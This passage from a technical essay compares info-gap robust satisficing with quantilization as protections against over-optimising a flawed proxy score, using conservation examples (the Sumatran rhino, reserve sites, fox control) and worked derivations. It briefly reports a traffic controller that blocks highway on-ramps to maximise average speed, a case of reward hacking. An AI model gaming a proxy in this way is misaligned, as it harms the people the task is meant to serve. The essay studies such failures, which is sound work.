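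The reversal may also explain how people bet. Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on Robust-Satisficing Behavior*, applies it to an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg with two urns of 100 balls. One holds 49 white and 51 black balls, and the other holds white and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people bet on the known urn when black wins, and again when white wins. No single guess about the unknown urn justifies both choices, because if it holds fewer than 51 black balls, it holds more than 49 white ones. Suppose someone guesses that the unknown urn is half white, but regards that guess as twice as uncertain as the figure for the known urn. When white wins, the unknown urn has the better predicted chance, 0.50 against 0.49. But the known urn is more robust for any required chance below about 0.48. This makes the common choice understandable, but doesn't prove that it is wise.

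A stronger reason to maximize robustness is that, under certain conditions, it also maximizes the probability of success. Ben-Haim calls such results proxy theorems. Suppose the true scores in the earlier example are 10 − 5e for A and 8 − e for B, where e is a random error with the same distribution for both actions. A meets the requirement when e is at most (10 − r_c)/5, and B meets it when e is at most 8 − r_c. As long as both predictions meet the requirement, these limits are the two robustness values, so the more robust action is at least as likely to succeed, whatever the distribution of e. The decision maker still doesn't know the probability of success, which might be low for both actions.

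The condition is demanding because the errors must have the same distribution once the analyst divides them by the chosen scale. If A's true errors are much smaller than the scale implies, A may be more likely to succeed even where its robustness is lower. Ben-Haim also finds that the result usually fails for two-sided targets, such as keeping a quantity within a band, because a policy that moves the quantity away from one limit brings it closer to the other.

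Info-gap theory also has a measure of favourable uncertainty called opportuneness, based on the smallest horizon at which a specified windfall becomes possible.

### Saving the Sumatran rhino

By the mid-1980s the Sumatran rhino survived only in a few small populations, and logging and dams threatened its unprotected habitat. In 1987 Maguire, Seal and Brussard used a decision tree to compare ways of saving it and found that captive breeding had the highest expected value. When conservationists tried captive breeding, numbers did not rise, and the captures substantially harmed at least some of the wild populations.

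Regan, Ben-Haim and colleagues (2005), in *Robust Decision-Making under Severe Uncertainty for Conservation Management*, reworked a simplified version of the decision. They considered three options and four possible causes of decline, one of which was demographic accidents, meaning chance runs of deaths or failed births in a small population. For each option under each cause, they estimated the probability that the population would survive for 30 years:

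| Cause of decline | Probability of cause | Translocation | New reserve | Captive breeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poaching | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Loss of habitat | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Demographic accidents | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Disease | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Expected survival probability | | 0.095 | 0.140 | 0.195 |

Regan and colleagues chose the numbers subjectively, as an illustration. They also assumed only one cause was at work, although they thought the rhino probably suffered from all four.

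They treated every probability in the table as uncertain and measured each error as a fraction of its estimate. At a horizon of 0.5, each probability could be up to 50 per cent above or below its estimate, as long as the probabilities of the four causes still added up to one. They required a minimum expected survival probability.

Captive breeding remained the best option only for small errors. Regan and colleagues report that the new reserve had the better worst case from a horizon of about 0.15 onward. If managers would accept an expected survival probability of 0.07, the new reserve was the most robust choice, with a robustness of about 0.34. If they required 0.12, they should choose captive breeding and accept its rather low robustness. No option had an expected survival probability above 0.2, even if all the estimates were right.

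The published table and error intervals put the switch much later, at a horizon of about 0.41. In the worst case, every survival probability falls by the fraction h, and the probabilities of the causes shift toward demographic accidents, where all three options do worst. The expected survival probability is then

(1 − h)(0.195 − 0.185h) for captive breeding and (1 − h)(0.140 − 0.050h) for the new reserve.

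These are equal, at about 0.07, when h is about 0.41. The two options are therefore almost exactly tied at a requirement of 0.07, and the new reserve has a clear advantage only for requirements well below that. The reversal does occur, but only with larger errors and lower requirements than the paper reports.

The reversal comes from errors in the probabilities of the four causes. Errors in the survival probabilities alone could never change the ranking, because in the formulas they produce the factor (1 − h), which is the same for both options. Captive breeding gets almost all its expected value from cases where the cause is poaching, habitat loss or disease. It does almost nothing for a population that is dying out through demographic accidents, which already have a probability of 0.5 and could be more likely still.

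The fractional scale also treats small estimates as precise in absolute terms, whether or not anyone has grounds for that precision. At a horizon of 1, captive breeding's survival probability under poaching, estimated at 0.9, could be anywhere between 0 and 1, but its survival probability under demographic accidents, estimated at 0.01, could be no higher than 0.02. Both estimates came from the same kind of subjective judgement.

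Regan and colleagues write that decisions based on maximum expected value are "maximally vulnerable to uncertainty". This doesn't hold in general, because in their own example captive breeding has both the highest expected value and the greatest robustness when the requirement is 0.12. The failure of the actual programme doesn't prove the claim either, because they list wrong probabilities and utilities as only one possible explanation. The original analysis might also have left out a relevant cause or treated overlapping causes as separate, or the rhino might have been in one of the situations where captive breeding was likely to fail.

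### Choosing sites for a nature reserve

*Planning for robust reserve networks using uncertainty analysis* (Moilanen, Runge and colleagues, 2006) applies info-gap theory to choosing a set of sites that protects several species at an acceptable cost, a problem conservation planners normally solve by computer. The cheapest set that meets a target for every species usually leaves at least one species barely at its target, so a small error in the data is enough to make the plan fail.

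In their illustration, which uses hypothetical data, a planner can protect three of fifteen sites and wants to conserve three species, X, Y and Z. The planner has an estimate of the probability that each species occurs at each site. A species' expected number of occurrences is the sum of its probabilities over the three chosen sites, and the planner judges each choice of sites by the species with the lowest sum.

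These probabilities were the uncertain quantities. Unlike Regan and colleagues, Moilanen and colleagues gave each estimate its own error weight, which could be its standard error or half the width of a confidence interval. A probability can then be too high by at most h times its weight. For example, sites 1 and 2 both have an estimated probability of 0.5 for species Y, but the weight is 0.1 at site 1 and 0.5 at site 2. A planner who looked only at the estimates would rate the two sites equally for Y.

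On the best estimates, sites 2, 10 and 12 make the best design, with a lowest total of 1.3. At a robustness of 0.5, Moilanen and colleagues recommend sites 1, 11 and 12 instead. These are the worst-case totals for the two designs:

| Sites | Species X | Species Y | Species Z | Lowest total at h = 0 | Lowest total at h = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 10 and 12 | 1.35 − 0.3h | 1.30 − 0.5h | 1.30 − 0.6h | 1.30 | 1.00 |
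| 1, 11 and 12 | 1.10 − 0.1h | 1.40 − 0.1h | 1.60 − 0.8h | 1.10 | 1.05 |

The planner gives up 0.20 in the predicted result to gain 0.05 in the worst case at that horizon. The preference between these two designs changes at a target of 1.06, where both have a robustness of 0.4.

Moilanen and colleagues explain that robust designs tend to consist of sites with reliable estimates. This is why the recommended design replaces site 2 with site 1, which makes the total for Y much more certain. But its total for Z is less certain than the original design's. It is more robust because its predicted total for Z is high enough to absorb a larger error. Info-gap robustness depends on the safety margin relative to the possible error, so a planner can increase it by widening the margin or reducing the possible error.

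The weights also give the horizon a more concrete meaning than it had in the rhino study. If the weights are standard errors, a horizon of 0.5 corresponds roughly to a 40 per cent confidence interval, which is modest protection. This interpretation brings probability back into the analysis and is only as reliable as the standard errors.

Two designs can have equal overall robustness but differ in their robustness for individual species. With a target of 1.0, sites 1, 11 and 12 have a robustness of 0.75, as do sites 2, 11 and 12, because species Z limits both designs. For species X and Y, the design with site 1 has robustness values of 1 and 4, while the design with site 2 has 0.75 and 0.8. Moilanen and colleagues therefore prefer the design with site 1. They recommend info-gap analysis as standard practice in computational reserve planning, but leave to politics the choice of targets and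 how to balance one species against another.

They also consider a planner who wants a species to survive in at least one site. For species X, sites 1, 2 and 3 have estimated probabilities of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.85. If the populations are independent, the probability of at least one occurrence is

1 − 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.99925.

If every estimate is too high by its full weight, this falls to 0.9875. But neighbouring populations often suffer the same bad years. If the three populations in that worst case also rose and fell together, the extra sites would add no protection and the probability would be only 0.8. Increasing h doesn't cover this possibility, because the sets contain only errors in the probabilities for individual sites, and independence is part of the system model.

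## Both guarantees written as one worst-case problem

A quantilizer's guarantee, like the reserve planner's robustness, covers only a stated set of errors. When written in the same notation, the two methods differ in the set of errors over which they take the worst case and in the number that the decision maker fixes in advance.

Let S be any rule for choosing actions, and let S(a) be the probability that it picks action a. A rule that always picks the same action gives that action a probability of 1. U_S is the average proxy score of the actions that S picks, and V_S is their average true value.

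### Taylor's worst-case formulation

Quantilization is a form of maximin, as Jessica Taylor showed in a short post of 2016, *Another view of quantilizers*. She assumed that the proxy is close to the true value on average under γ:

Σ γ(a)|U(a) − V(a)| ≤ k.

Many different functions V satisfy this condition. Taylor looked for the rule S that maximizes V_S under the worst such V, and found that it is always a q-quantilizer for some q that depends on k.

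Her condition limits errors in both directions, whereas hidden cost counts only overstatement. The answer is the same, because the worst V never exceeds U. Understating any action's value would use up part of the error budget and raise V_S. The whole budget therefore goes into hidden cost, and the earlier proof that no other rule can guarantee more applies.

The same proof gives the worst case for any rule. Let M be the largest value of S(a)/γ(a), the ratio between how often S takes an action and how often γ does. The most damaging V puts the whole hidden cost on the action with that ratio, so

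lowest V_S = U_S − Mk.

For the 0.3-quantilizer in the ten-action example, M is 10/3, and k = 0.5 gives the same guaranteed value of 7.33 as before.

Taylor also lets the decision maker do nothing, which has a value of zero, so acting is worthwhile only if the quantilizer guarantees more than zero. With the ten actions, imitating γ has the best guarantee once k reaches 4.5, and that guarantee is 5.5 − k. A decision maker who thinks the average error could be 5.5 or more should therefore do nothing.

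### Fixing the error or fixing the requirement

If the size of the average error is unknown, h can replace k. Each rule then has a line, U_S − Mh, which starts at the rule's average score and falls by M for every unit of average error. A quantilizer's designer fixes the error at k and picks the rule whose line is highest there, while a robust satisficer fixes the requirement r_c and picks the rule whose line stays above r_c up to the largest average error.

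Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin (2025), in *Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks*, draw the same contrast between robust optimization, which needs the size of the error set as an input, and robust satisficing, which needs a target. They argue that experts in a field can choose a target more easily. An expert who guesses the size of the set instead will be overcautious if the guess is too large and overconfident if it is too small. The two approaches are closely related mathematically, since classical robust optimization problems can be rewritten as a search for the largest error set that still permits a given target, according to *The Benefit of Uncertainty Coupling in Robust and Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2023).

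In *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010), Sniedovich calls info-gap's robustness model an instance of maximin. Ben-Haim agrees that an observer can always describe a robust satisficer as a maximin chooser with a suitable belief about the horizon of uncertainty. But he points out that decision makers can't adjust their beliefs to make the two rules agree, so the rules may give them different advice.

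Suppose someone needs an average true value of 6.5 from the ten actions and believes the average error could be as large as 2. The maximin choice is the 0.6-quantilizer, which guarantees about 4.17, less than the requirement. The most robust rule for this requirement is the 0.4-quantilizer. It guarantees only 3.5 if the average error is 2, but it meets the requirement for average errors up to 0.8, while the 0.6-quantilizer meets it only up to 0.6.

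Ben-Haim would choose the 0.4-quantilizer because it meets the requirement over a larger range of errors. That makes sense for a firm that goes bankrupt at any value below 6.5, since a larger shortfall does it no further harm, but less sense if every lost point makes things worse. The choice between the two methods therefore depends partly on whether falling below the requirement causes a sudden, large loss or the requirement is only a preference.

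### When every score can be wrong by the same amount

In one simple info-gap model, every score can be wrong by up to h:

|U(a) − V(a)| ≤ h for every action a.

In the worst case every action is worth h less than its score, so V_S is U_S − h for any rule. The robustness of a rule is then

ĥ(S, r_c) = U_S − r_c.

The tolerated error is largest for the rule with the highest average score, which is to always take the top-scoring action. With a requirement of 6.5, always taking the action scored 10 tolerates an error of 3.5, while drawing evenly from the actions scored 7 to 10 tolerates only 2. With this error set, a robust satisficer therefore behaves exactly like a proxy maximizer, whatever the requirement. If a wider search found a bizarre action scored 50, that action would count as the most robust.

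A uniform limit also fits many real proxies badly. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars are supposed to reduce everyone's commuting time. The proxy is the average speed of all vehicles, since higher speeds go with shorter commutes in ordinary driving. A controller that maximizes average speed learns to block the highway on-ramps. Traffic on the highway then moves freely, but the cars on the ramps stop and their commutes become arbitrarily long. No fixed h covers that error, although it hardly ever arises among human drivers.

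Analysts can instead give each action its own error weight, as Moilanen and colleagues did for each site. Ben-Haim (2019) calls these envelope-bound models in *Lecture Notes on Info-Gap Uncertainty*. In the earlier comparison of actions A and B, the weights were 5 and 1, and the robust satisficer chose the lower-scoring B for any requirement below 7.5.

These weights restrain the pursuit of high scores, but the analyst has to know which scores to trust less. The weights also give no reason to randomize, because a random rule's robustness is its average margin over the requirement divided by its average weight, which cannot exceed the robustness of the most robust action it might draw.

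### When only the average error is limited

An info-gap analyst could also adopt Taylor's condition and let h limit the average absolute error under γ. This is a legitimate info-gap model, because Ben-Haim's lecture notes allow error sets of any shape, as long as they include zero error and raising h never removes an error. The notes also advise analysts to use the strictest family of sets that fits what they know, and someone who knows only that scores are accurate on average under γ has no grounds for a stricter family. The analyst must leave out actions that γ never takes, because even h = 0 would allow any error on them.

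The lowest V_S at horizon h is U_S − Mh, so the robustness of a rule is

ĥ(S, r_c) = (U_S − r_c)/M.

The average error a rule tolerates is the margin between its average score and the requirement, divided by M, the largest ratio of chosen to base probability. With a requirement of 6.5, always taking the action scored 10 has a margin of 3.5 and an M of 10, so it tolerates an average error of 0.35. An even draw from the actions scored 7 to 10 has a margin of only 2, but its M is 2.5, so it tolerates 0.8, the most any rule can.

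If at least one action in γ's support scores above the requirement, the most robust rule is to draw from γ restricted to the actions that do. This general result is derived from Taylor's formulation, not quoted as a theorem from her or Ben-Haim.

To prove it, let w(a) = S(a)/M. Because M is the largest ratio, w(a) always lies between 0 and γ(a). The probabilities S(a) add up to 1, so the robustness of S can also be written as

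Σ w(a) × (U(a) − r_c).

Actions that score above r_c contribute positive terms, which are largest when w(a) = γ(a). Actions that score below r_c contribute negative terms unless w(a) = 0. No rule can therefore have a robustness greater than

Σ γ(a) × max(U(a) − r_c, 0).

Let q be the total probability under γ of the actions that score above r_c. The q-quantilizer draws from γ restricted to those actions. Its M is 1/q, so w(a) equals γ(a) for the actions above r_c and zero for the rest, and the rule reaches the maximum. Actions that score exactly r_c don't affect the robustness.

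For the ten actions, the result gives these values:

| Requirement r_c | Actions in the most robust draw | q | Average error it tolerates | Average error tolerated by always taking action 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 | 10 only | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 8.5 | 9 and 10 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 7.5 | 8 to 10 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 6.5 | 7 to 10 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| 5.5 | 6 to 10 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.45 |
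| 3.5 | 4 to 10 | 0.7 | 2.45 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 1 to 10 | 1.0 | 5.00 | 0.95 |

A decision maker who sets a lower requirement can stay closer to γ and tolerate much more error. Lowering the requirement gives the maximizer little extra tolerance, because it loses 10 points for every unit of average error.

Taylor's problem has the same solutions. With k = 0.5 the best guaranteed value is 7.33, and with a requirement of 7.33 the greatest robustness is 0.5. A designer who can estimate the average error and a planner who knows only the requirement will therefore choose the same rule whenever their two numbers correspond, as 0.5 and 7.33 do here.

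Benjamin Kolb arrived at this rule differently in *Scalable Soft Optimization*, a proposal for testing quantilization in systems that learn by trial and error. He recommends sampling from a reference distribution but keeping only samples whose scores reach a threshold, and lowering the threshold to get more typical behaviour. According to the info-gap derivation, the threshold should equal the average true value that the decision maker needs.

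The derivation also improves on a threshold alone, because a planner can tell from the robustness figure when the threshold is too ambitious. Suppose only one action in a million under γ scores above the threshold, and it does so by one point. The most robust rule always takes this action, but it tolerates an average error of only one millionth of a point. The planner would then have good reason to lower the threshold.

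### A requirement on the average or on every draw

Because V_S is an average, the result doesn't suit someone who builds a single bridge and needs that bridge to be good enough.

Suppose that every action in the draw must meet the requirement. An action fails once its hidden cost exceeds U(a) − r_c, which can happen once the average error exceeds γ(a) × (U(a) − r_c). With a requirement of 6.5, the action scored 7 can fail once the average error exceeds 0.05, so the 0.4-quantilizer's robustness drops from 0.8 to 0.05. Always taking the action scored 10 still tolerates an average error of up to 0.35. Randomizing never helps under this stricter requirement, because the draw's robustness equals that of its least robust action.

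The average-error set still favours actions that γ takes often. An action scored 8 that γ took 30 per cent of the time would tolerate an average error of 0.45 and would rank above an action scored 10 that γ took 10 per cent of the time. An action scored 10 that γ took once in a million times would tolerate almost no error.

Some recent work on robust satisficing also considers how far a decision falls short when it misses the target. Saday and colleagues describe a version based on fragility, the smallest number κ for which the outcome never falls below the target by more than κ times the size of the error. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) likewise starts from an acceptable target and minimizes fragility.

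With a limit on the average error, the fragility of a rule is M if its average score meets the target. The least fragile rule is therefore a quantilizer too, but a more cautious one. For a target of 6.5, it is the 0.8-quantilizer, which draws evenly from the actions scored 3 to 10. Its average score is exactly 6.5, which leaves no margin, but it can lose only 1.25 points per unit of average error, while the 0.4-quantilizer can lose 2.5. Once the average error exceeds 1.6, the 0.8-quantilizer has the better guarantee. Two planners with the same target and the same error set could reasonably choose quite different values of q.

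### When the root-mean-square error is limited

A third error set limits the root-mean-square error under γ, which gives more weight to large errors than a plain average does:

Σ γ(a)(U(a) − V(a))² ≤ h².

Ben-Haim's lecture notes describe a similar set for earthquakes, extreme winds and currency fluctuations. It limits the total squared deviation over time, so a disturbance can be very large if it is brief. The set used here replaces moments in time with actions, so an error can be very large if the action is rare under γ.

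The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the greatest possible loss. If c(a) is the hidden cost of action a, then

Σ S(a)c(a) = Σ γ(a) × (S(a)/γ(a)) × c(a) ≤ h × √(Σ S(a)²/γ(a)).

The sum under the root equals 1 + χ², where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of S from γ. This divergence is zero when S copies γ, and it grows rapidly when S takes some actions much more often than γ does. The two sides are equal when each action's hidden cost is proportional to S(a)/γ(a), so

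lowest V_S = U_S − h√(1 + χ²),

and the robustness of a rule is (U_S − r_c)/√(1 + χ²).

The most robust rule again uses only the actions that score above the requirement, but it favours the higher-scoring ones. It gives each of them a probability proportional to γ(a) × (U(a) − r_c). With a requirement of 6.5, the actions scored 7, 8, 9 and 10 have probabilities of about 0.06, 0.19, 0.31 and 0.44. This table compares that weighted draw with the other two rules:

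| What h limits | Always action 10 | Weighted draw from 7 to 10 | Even draw from 7 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest error on any action | 3.50 | 2.63 | 2.00 |
| Root-mean-square error under γ | 1.11 | 1.45 | 1.26 |
| Average error under γ | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Every row uses the same actions, scores, requirement and info-gap procedure, yet each has a different winner. So the protection against over-optimizing the proxy comes from the shape of the error set, not from the requirement or from maximizing robustness.

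The sets differ most in the errors they permit on rare actions. For an action that γ takes one time in a million, the first set permits an error of h, the second 1,000h and the third 1,000,000h. The larger the possible error on a rare action, the more a rule can lose by taking that action often. The average-error set is the easiest to defend, because any V that satisfies one of the other two limits also satisfies this one. However, the same rule tolerates a smaller h under this set.

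### Chi-squared penalties and correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues arrived at a chi-squared penalty from a different assumption. They suppose that the proxy and the true value have a known positive correlation r under a base policy, which plays the part of γ. If σ_U and σ_V are the standard deviations of the proxy and the true value under γ, and U_γ and V_γ are their averages, the theorem is

(V_S − V_γ)/σ_V ≥ (1/r) × [(U_S − U_γ)/σ_U − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

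To prove the theorem, we measure both quantities in standard deviations from their averages. The proxy then equals r times the true value plus a remainder, which under γ has an average of zero and a variance of 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, switching from γ to S changes the average remainder by at most √((1 − r²)χ²). Subtracting this from the gain in the proxy and dividing by r gives the result. The theorem has χ² where the earlier formula has 1 + χ² because the theorem concerns improvement over γ, so an error shared equally by all actions cancels out.

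In the ten-action example, the theorem guarantees that the 0.4-quantilizer does better than γ if the correlation is above about 0.52. It guarantees the same for the maximizer, which always takes the action scored 10, only if the correlation is above about 0.85. At lower correlations the maximizer might still do better than γ, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Laidlaw and colleagues apply their penalty to how often a system visits each situation and takes each action there. In their tests, this penalty usually matched or beat the standard Kullback–Leibler penalty. The theorem shows that the true value has improved when the right-hand side is above zero, but they stress that it doesn't ensure that any improvement is possible.

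The Kullback–Leibler penalty also has a matching error set, but a much narrower one. By a standard inequality, a rule's expected hidden cost is at most its divergence from γ plus the logarithm of the average of e^c under γ. The penalty therefore protects when that average is known to be small. For example, if the average is at most 2, an action that γ takes once in a million times can have a hidden cost of at most about 14.5.

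Heavy-tailed errors, such as power-law errors, can make that average infinite. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) therefore finds that the Kullback–Leibler penalty doesn't protect against them. The system described earlier spends 5 per cent of its time on a one-in-a-million action. Its Kullback–Leibler divergence is small, but its loss could be 50 times the root-mean-square error under γ.

Other kinds of knowledge lead to rules that aren't quantilizers. Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, gives each action a probability distribution over its possible true values instead of a single score. Gillen assumes a limit on the average log loss under γ. This loss is high when the distributions give little probability to the true values. A designer could estimate the average by testing the distributions on examples not used to fit them. In Gillen's toy examples, the rule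 with the best worst case sometimes leaves out the highest-scoring actions as well as the lowest-scoring ones, because the estimates at the top are too noisy to rely on. A quantilizer always keeps the highest-scoring actions because it doesn't use information about where the noise is.

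## Harms nobody listed and quantities somebody misjudged

A quantilizer's designer can guard against an error without describing it, but an info-gap analyst can't, because the info-gap guarantee covers only the quantities and functions the analyst included in the sets of possible errors.

Suppose a conservation agency wants to protect native species from introduced foxes. It scores ten plans by how many species each should save, from 1 to 10, and the score leaves out how much the foxes suffer.

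*The Animal Welfare Consequences and Moral Implications of Lethal and Non-Lethal Fox Control Methods* (de Ridder and Knight, 2024) reports that that suffering can be severe. The paper discusses fox control to protect livestock, but a conservation agency could use the same methods. A fox in a neck snare may take several hours to suffocate. A leg trap can hold a fox for up to 24 hours without food or water, and some foxes chew the trapped limb. The poison 1080, common in Australia and New Zealand, usually takes effect 30 minutes to three hours after a fox eats it. The fox runs wildly, retches, and then convulses.

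Let the true value of a plan be the number of species it saves minus the suffering it causes, measured in species. A harm of 5 is suffering that the agency would consider as bad as losing five species if it thought about it. The base distribution γ reflects what wildlife managers usually do, and gives each plan a probability of 0.1.

### When only the top-scoring plan causes harm

Suppose the plan scored 10 is the only one that uses poison, which causes suffering with a harm of 5, and the other nine plans cause none. As in the earlier ten-action example, a maximizer then gets a true value of 5, while the 0.3-quantilizer gets 7.33, exactly its guarantee for a base cost of 0.5. The guarantee holds even if nobody at the agency thought of poison or suffering, as long as the agency is right that the scores of customary plans overstate their true value by no more than 0.5 on average.

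An info-gap analyst might let every species count be wrong by up to h. As before, this makes the top-scoring plan the most robust. The guarantee may be correct, because the poison plan may well save as many species as the agency needs. But it covers only species counts, so a larger h adds worse counts to the uncertainty sets without ever adding the suffering of poisoned foxes.

### Adding an unknown term to the model

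An info-gap analyst can reply that the uncertain item may be a whole function, and that the analyst doesn't have to know its shape.

*Info-gap Decision Theory For Engineering Design* (Ben-Haim, 2005) gives the example of a cantilever, a beam fixed at one end. The engineer estimates that the load is uniform, but the real load could vary along the beam in any pattern. At horizon h, the set of possible loads contains every pattern that stays within h of the estimate at each point. The worst pattern has the heaviest permitted load at every point, so the engineer can calculate the robustness without listing the others. If the beam can bear 1.5 times the stress that the estimated load would cause, it tolerates a load up to 50 per cent above the estimate at every point.

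The same chapter covers errors in a model's form, such as a squared term that a straight-line model leaves out. Ben-Haim acknowledges there that even the best models are wrong in ways people perhaps cannot imagine. But every load in his cantilever example acts in a single plane, so none of the sets contains a sideways force, however large h becomes.

The agency's analyst could similarly add an unknown amount of suffering, w(a), to the model for each plan a:

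V(a) = U(a) − w(a), with 0 ≤ w(a) ≤ h × g(a).

The analyst doesn't need to know w, but has to choose g(a), which determines how large the suffering could be for one plan compared with another. The choice of g decides which plan is the most robust. With a requirement of 6.5 and the poison plan's actual harm of 5, the results are:

| What the analyst assumes about suffering | Most robust choice | True value |
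|---|---|---|
| The same limit for every plan | Plan scored 10 | 5.00 |
| A limit five times as high for the plan scored 10 | Plan scored 9 | 9.00 |
| A limit five times as high for the plan scored 9 | Plan scored 10 | 5.00 |
| A limit only on the average under γ | Even draw from plans scored 7 to 10 | 7.25 |

An analyst who suspects the right plan does better than the quantilizer, but one who suspects the wrong plan, or doesn't know which to suspect, chooses the poison plan even though the model now includes suffering. Limiting the average under γ avoids this without requiring anyone to suspect a particular plan, but the most robust rule is then a quantilizer, and the analyst has to trust γ just as the quantilizer's designer does.

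Statisticians face a similar choice when they doubt a probability distribution. In *Model Validation and Uncertainty Quantification, Volume 3*, Ben-Haim and Cogan consider a spring whose stiffness is random. They trust the estimated distribution within an interval around its centre and treat the size of its error outside that interval as unknown. The true distribution can then have tails of almost any shape, but the analyst still has to decide where the trusted interval ends.

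The agency can take some of its weights from welfare science. *Scientific Assessment of the Welfare of Trapped Mammals* (2022) reports how an expert panel scored ways of killing wild dogs in Australia. The panel judged that a padded leg-hold trap has moderate to severe effects even when trappers follow best practice, and that the total harm depends greatly on how the trapper then kills the dog.

The panel considered only the animals that trappers meant to catch, so a model based on its scores would leave out accidental victims. For example, *Mitigating Human Impacts on Wild Animal Welfare* (2023) mentions that the US government's Wildlife Services unintentionally killed 23 black bears in 2018.

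There is little evidence about other methods. *Is Wildlife Fertility Control Always Humane?* (2015) found that researchers had not assessed the welfare effects of fertility control as rigorously as those of killing. Most of the evidence was anecdotal or came from studies without proper controls. An analyst could assume severe suffering wherever there is doubt, a principle that de Ridder and Knight take from Sharp and Saunders, who designed the panel's scoring model.

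But that caution can favour a method that people know to be cruel. Suppose a trapping plan and a fertility control plan both score 9 before harm is subtracted. Trapping has a measured harm of 2, which could be up to 0.5h higher. Nobody has measured the harm from fertility control, which may be zero, so the analyst allows for up to 5h. If the score minus harm must be at least 6.5, trapping has a robustness of 1 and fertility control only 0.5.

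In an answer to frequently asked questions, Ben-Haim addresses the worry that his method hides "unknown-unknowns". He says that info-gap analysis supports value judgements about what people don't know, and that people still need those judgements to reach a decision. This is a reasonable defence of the method as an aid to thinking, but the guarantee still doesn't cover a harm that nobody put in the model.

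### When every customary plan causes harm

The quantilizer's advantage depends on the unlisted harm being rare or small under γ, but some harm in wildlife management is neither rare nor small. *Mitigating Human Impacts on Wild Animal Welfare* describes killing as the predominant approach, historically and today. Ranchers in the United States kill an estimated 500,000 coyotes a year, and Wildlife Services killed 2.6 million animals in 2018.

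Suppose each of the ten plans involves killing foxes, with a harm of 3. The base cost is then 3, and the results are:

| q | Average score | Guaranteed value for k = 3 | Actual true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 2.50 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 6.5 | 2.75 | 3.5 |
| 0.3 | 9.0 | −1.00 | 6.0 |
| 0.1 | 10.0 | −20.00 | 7.0 |

No quantilizer removes the harm, because every plan causes it. The 0.3-quantilizer doesn't make it worse either. Its guarantee is −1 because, as far as the designer knows, the average harm of 3 under γ could come from a harm of 10 on each of the top three plans and none on the others. A designer who knew only the average would choose q = 0.8, which has the best guarantee, 2.75. Since the harm is in fact the same for every plan, that choice would do 3.5 points worse on average than taking the plan scored 10.

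The agency is also likely to underestimate k. If it regards killing foxes as normal and still believes that k is 0.5, it will choose q = 0.3 and expect a true value of at least 7.33. It will get 6, which doesn't contradict the theorem because the theorem's assumption is false here.

Carey's 2019 post *When to use quantilization* justifies the assumption by arguing that people who write a score may forget some possible failures, but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. This is plausible for mistakes they recognize as mistakes. A programmer who often crashes a simulated car will probably remember to penalize crashes. It is much less plausible for a harm that a whole profession accepts. Lethal fox control may be an example, since de Ridder and Knight complain that moral debate about it is lacking.

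Listing the harm lets the agency look for a plan that avoids it. Suppose an eleventh plan trains foxes to find the native animals distasteful, scores 8 and causes no suffering. An analyst who subtracts 3 from each of the other plans will find the new plan best, with a true value of 8 against 7 for the plan scored 10. A quantilizer is unlikely to choose it, because the limit on rare disasters also applies to rare improvements. If γ excludes the plan, a quantilizer never chooses it. If managers would choose it one time in a hundred, a 0.3-quantilizer chooses it at most 3.3 per cent of the time. Managers would rarely choose the plan, because research on methods such as learned food aversion has often not got beyond experiments.

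Non-lethal methods can cause harms that an agency might also forget to list. De Ridder and Knight cite a study of 225 guardian dogs, 10 per cent of which killed predators between 2005 and 2017.

Subtracting suffering from species also assumes that one can make up for the other. The utilitarian Peter Singer would allow such weighing in principle. De Ridder and Knight explain that Tom Regan held that foxes have a right not to be harmed or killed, so no number of saved lambs would justify the harm. A quantilizer can partly accommodate Regan's view, since it violates the right at most 1/q times as often as γ does. But this limit doesn't help if every customary plan violates the right.

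### Unlisted benefits can conceal unlisted harms

A score can also leave out benefits. De Ridder and Knight cite an estimate that foxes kill about 700,000 lambs a year in Australia. A plan to protect native species from foxes may therefore save lambs as well.

Suppose that each of the nine lower-scoring plans has an unlisted benefit of 1, and the plan scored 10 has an unlisted harm of 9. The benefits and the harm cancel out under γ. An agency that compared average results with average scores would find no difference, and might conclude that k is zero and that it has no reason to be cautious. But the plan scored 10 is worth only 1, so the 0.3-quantilizer gets 6.67 on average instead of the 9 implied by the scores.

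The usual guarantee doesn't fail here, because hidden cost counts only overstatement. The true base cost is 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, which gives a guaranteed value of 6. The agency's mistake was to estimate k from a net difference. Carey proves a version of the guarantee for people who know only that net difference. If k is the average net shortfall under γ and no action has an unlisted benefit greater than b, then

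average V ≥ average U − k/q − b(1 − q)/q.

The extra term covers the case where every action outside the draw has the full benefit b. Those actions add b(1 − q) to the average under γ, which can hide an equal amount of harm among the actions inside the draw. For the 0.3-quantilizer with k = 0 and b = 1, the formula gives 9 − 0.7/0.3 = 6.67, which is exactly the value the quantilizer gets.

If unlisted benefits have no upper limit, they can hide any amount of harm. Carey shows that, in this case, only imitating γ has a guarantee based on the net difference. If harm is limited but benefits are not, the best guarantee comes from either imitating γ or taking the top-scoring action, never from a quantilizer in between. This fits a warning MIRI attributes to Taylor that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value.

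### When one misjudged number affects every plan

Info-gap analysis has the advantage when people know what might be wrong and how it affects each action. Suppose that all ten plans rely on releasing captive-bred animals and that suffering is no longer an issue. Each score assumes that half of the released animals survive their first year. For simplicity, let the number of species saved be proportional to the survival rate s, so that

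V(a) = U(a) × s/0.5.

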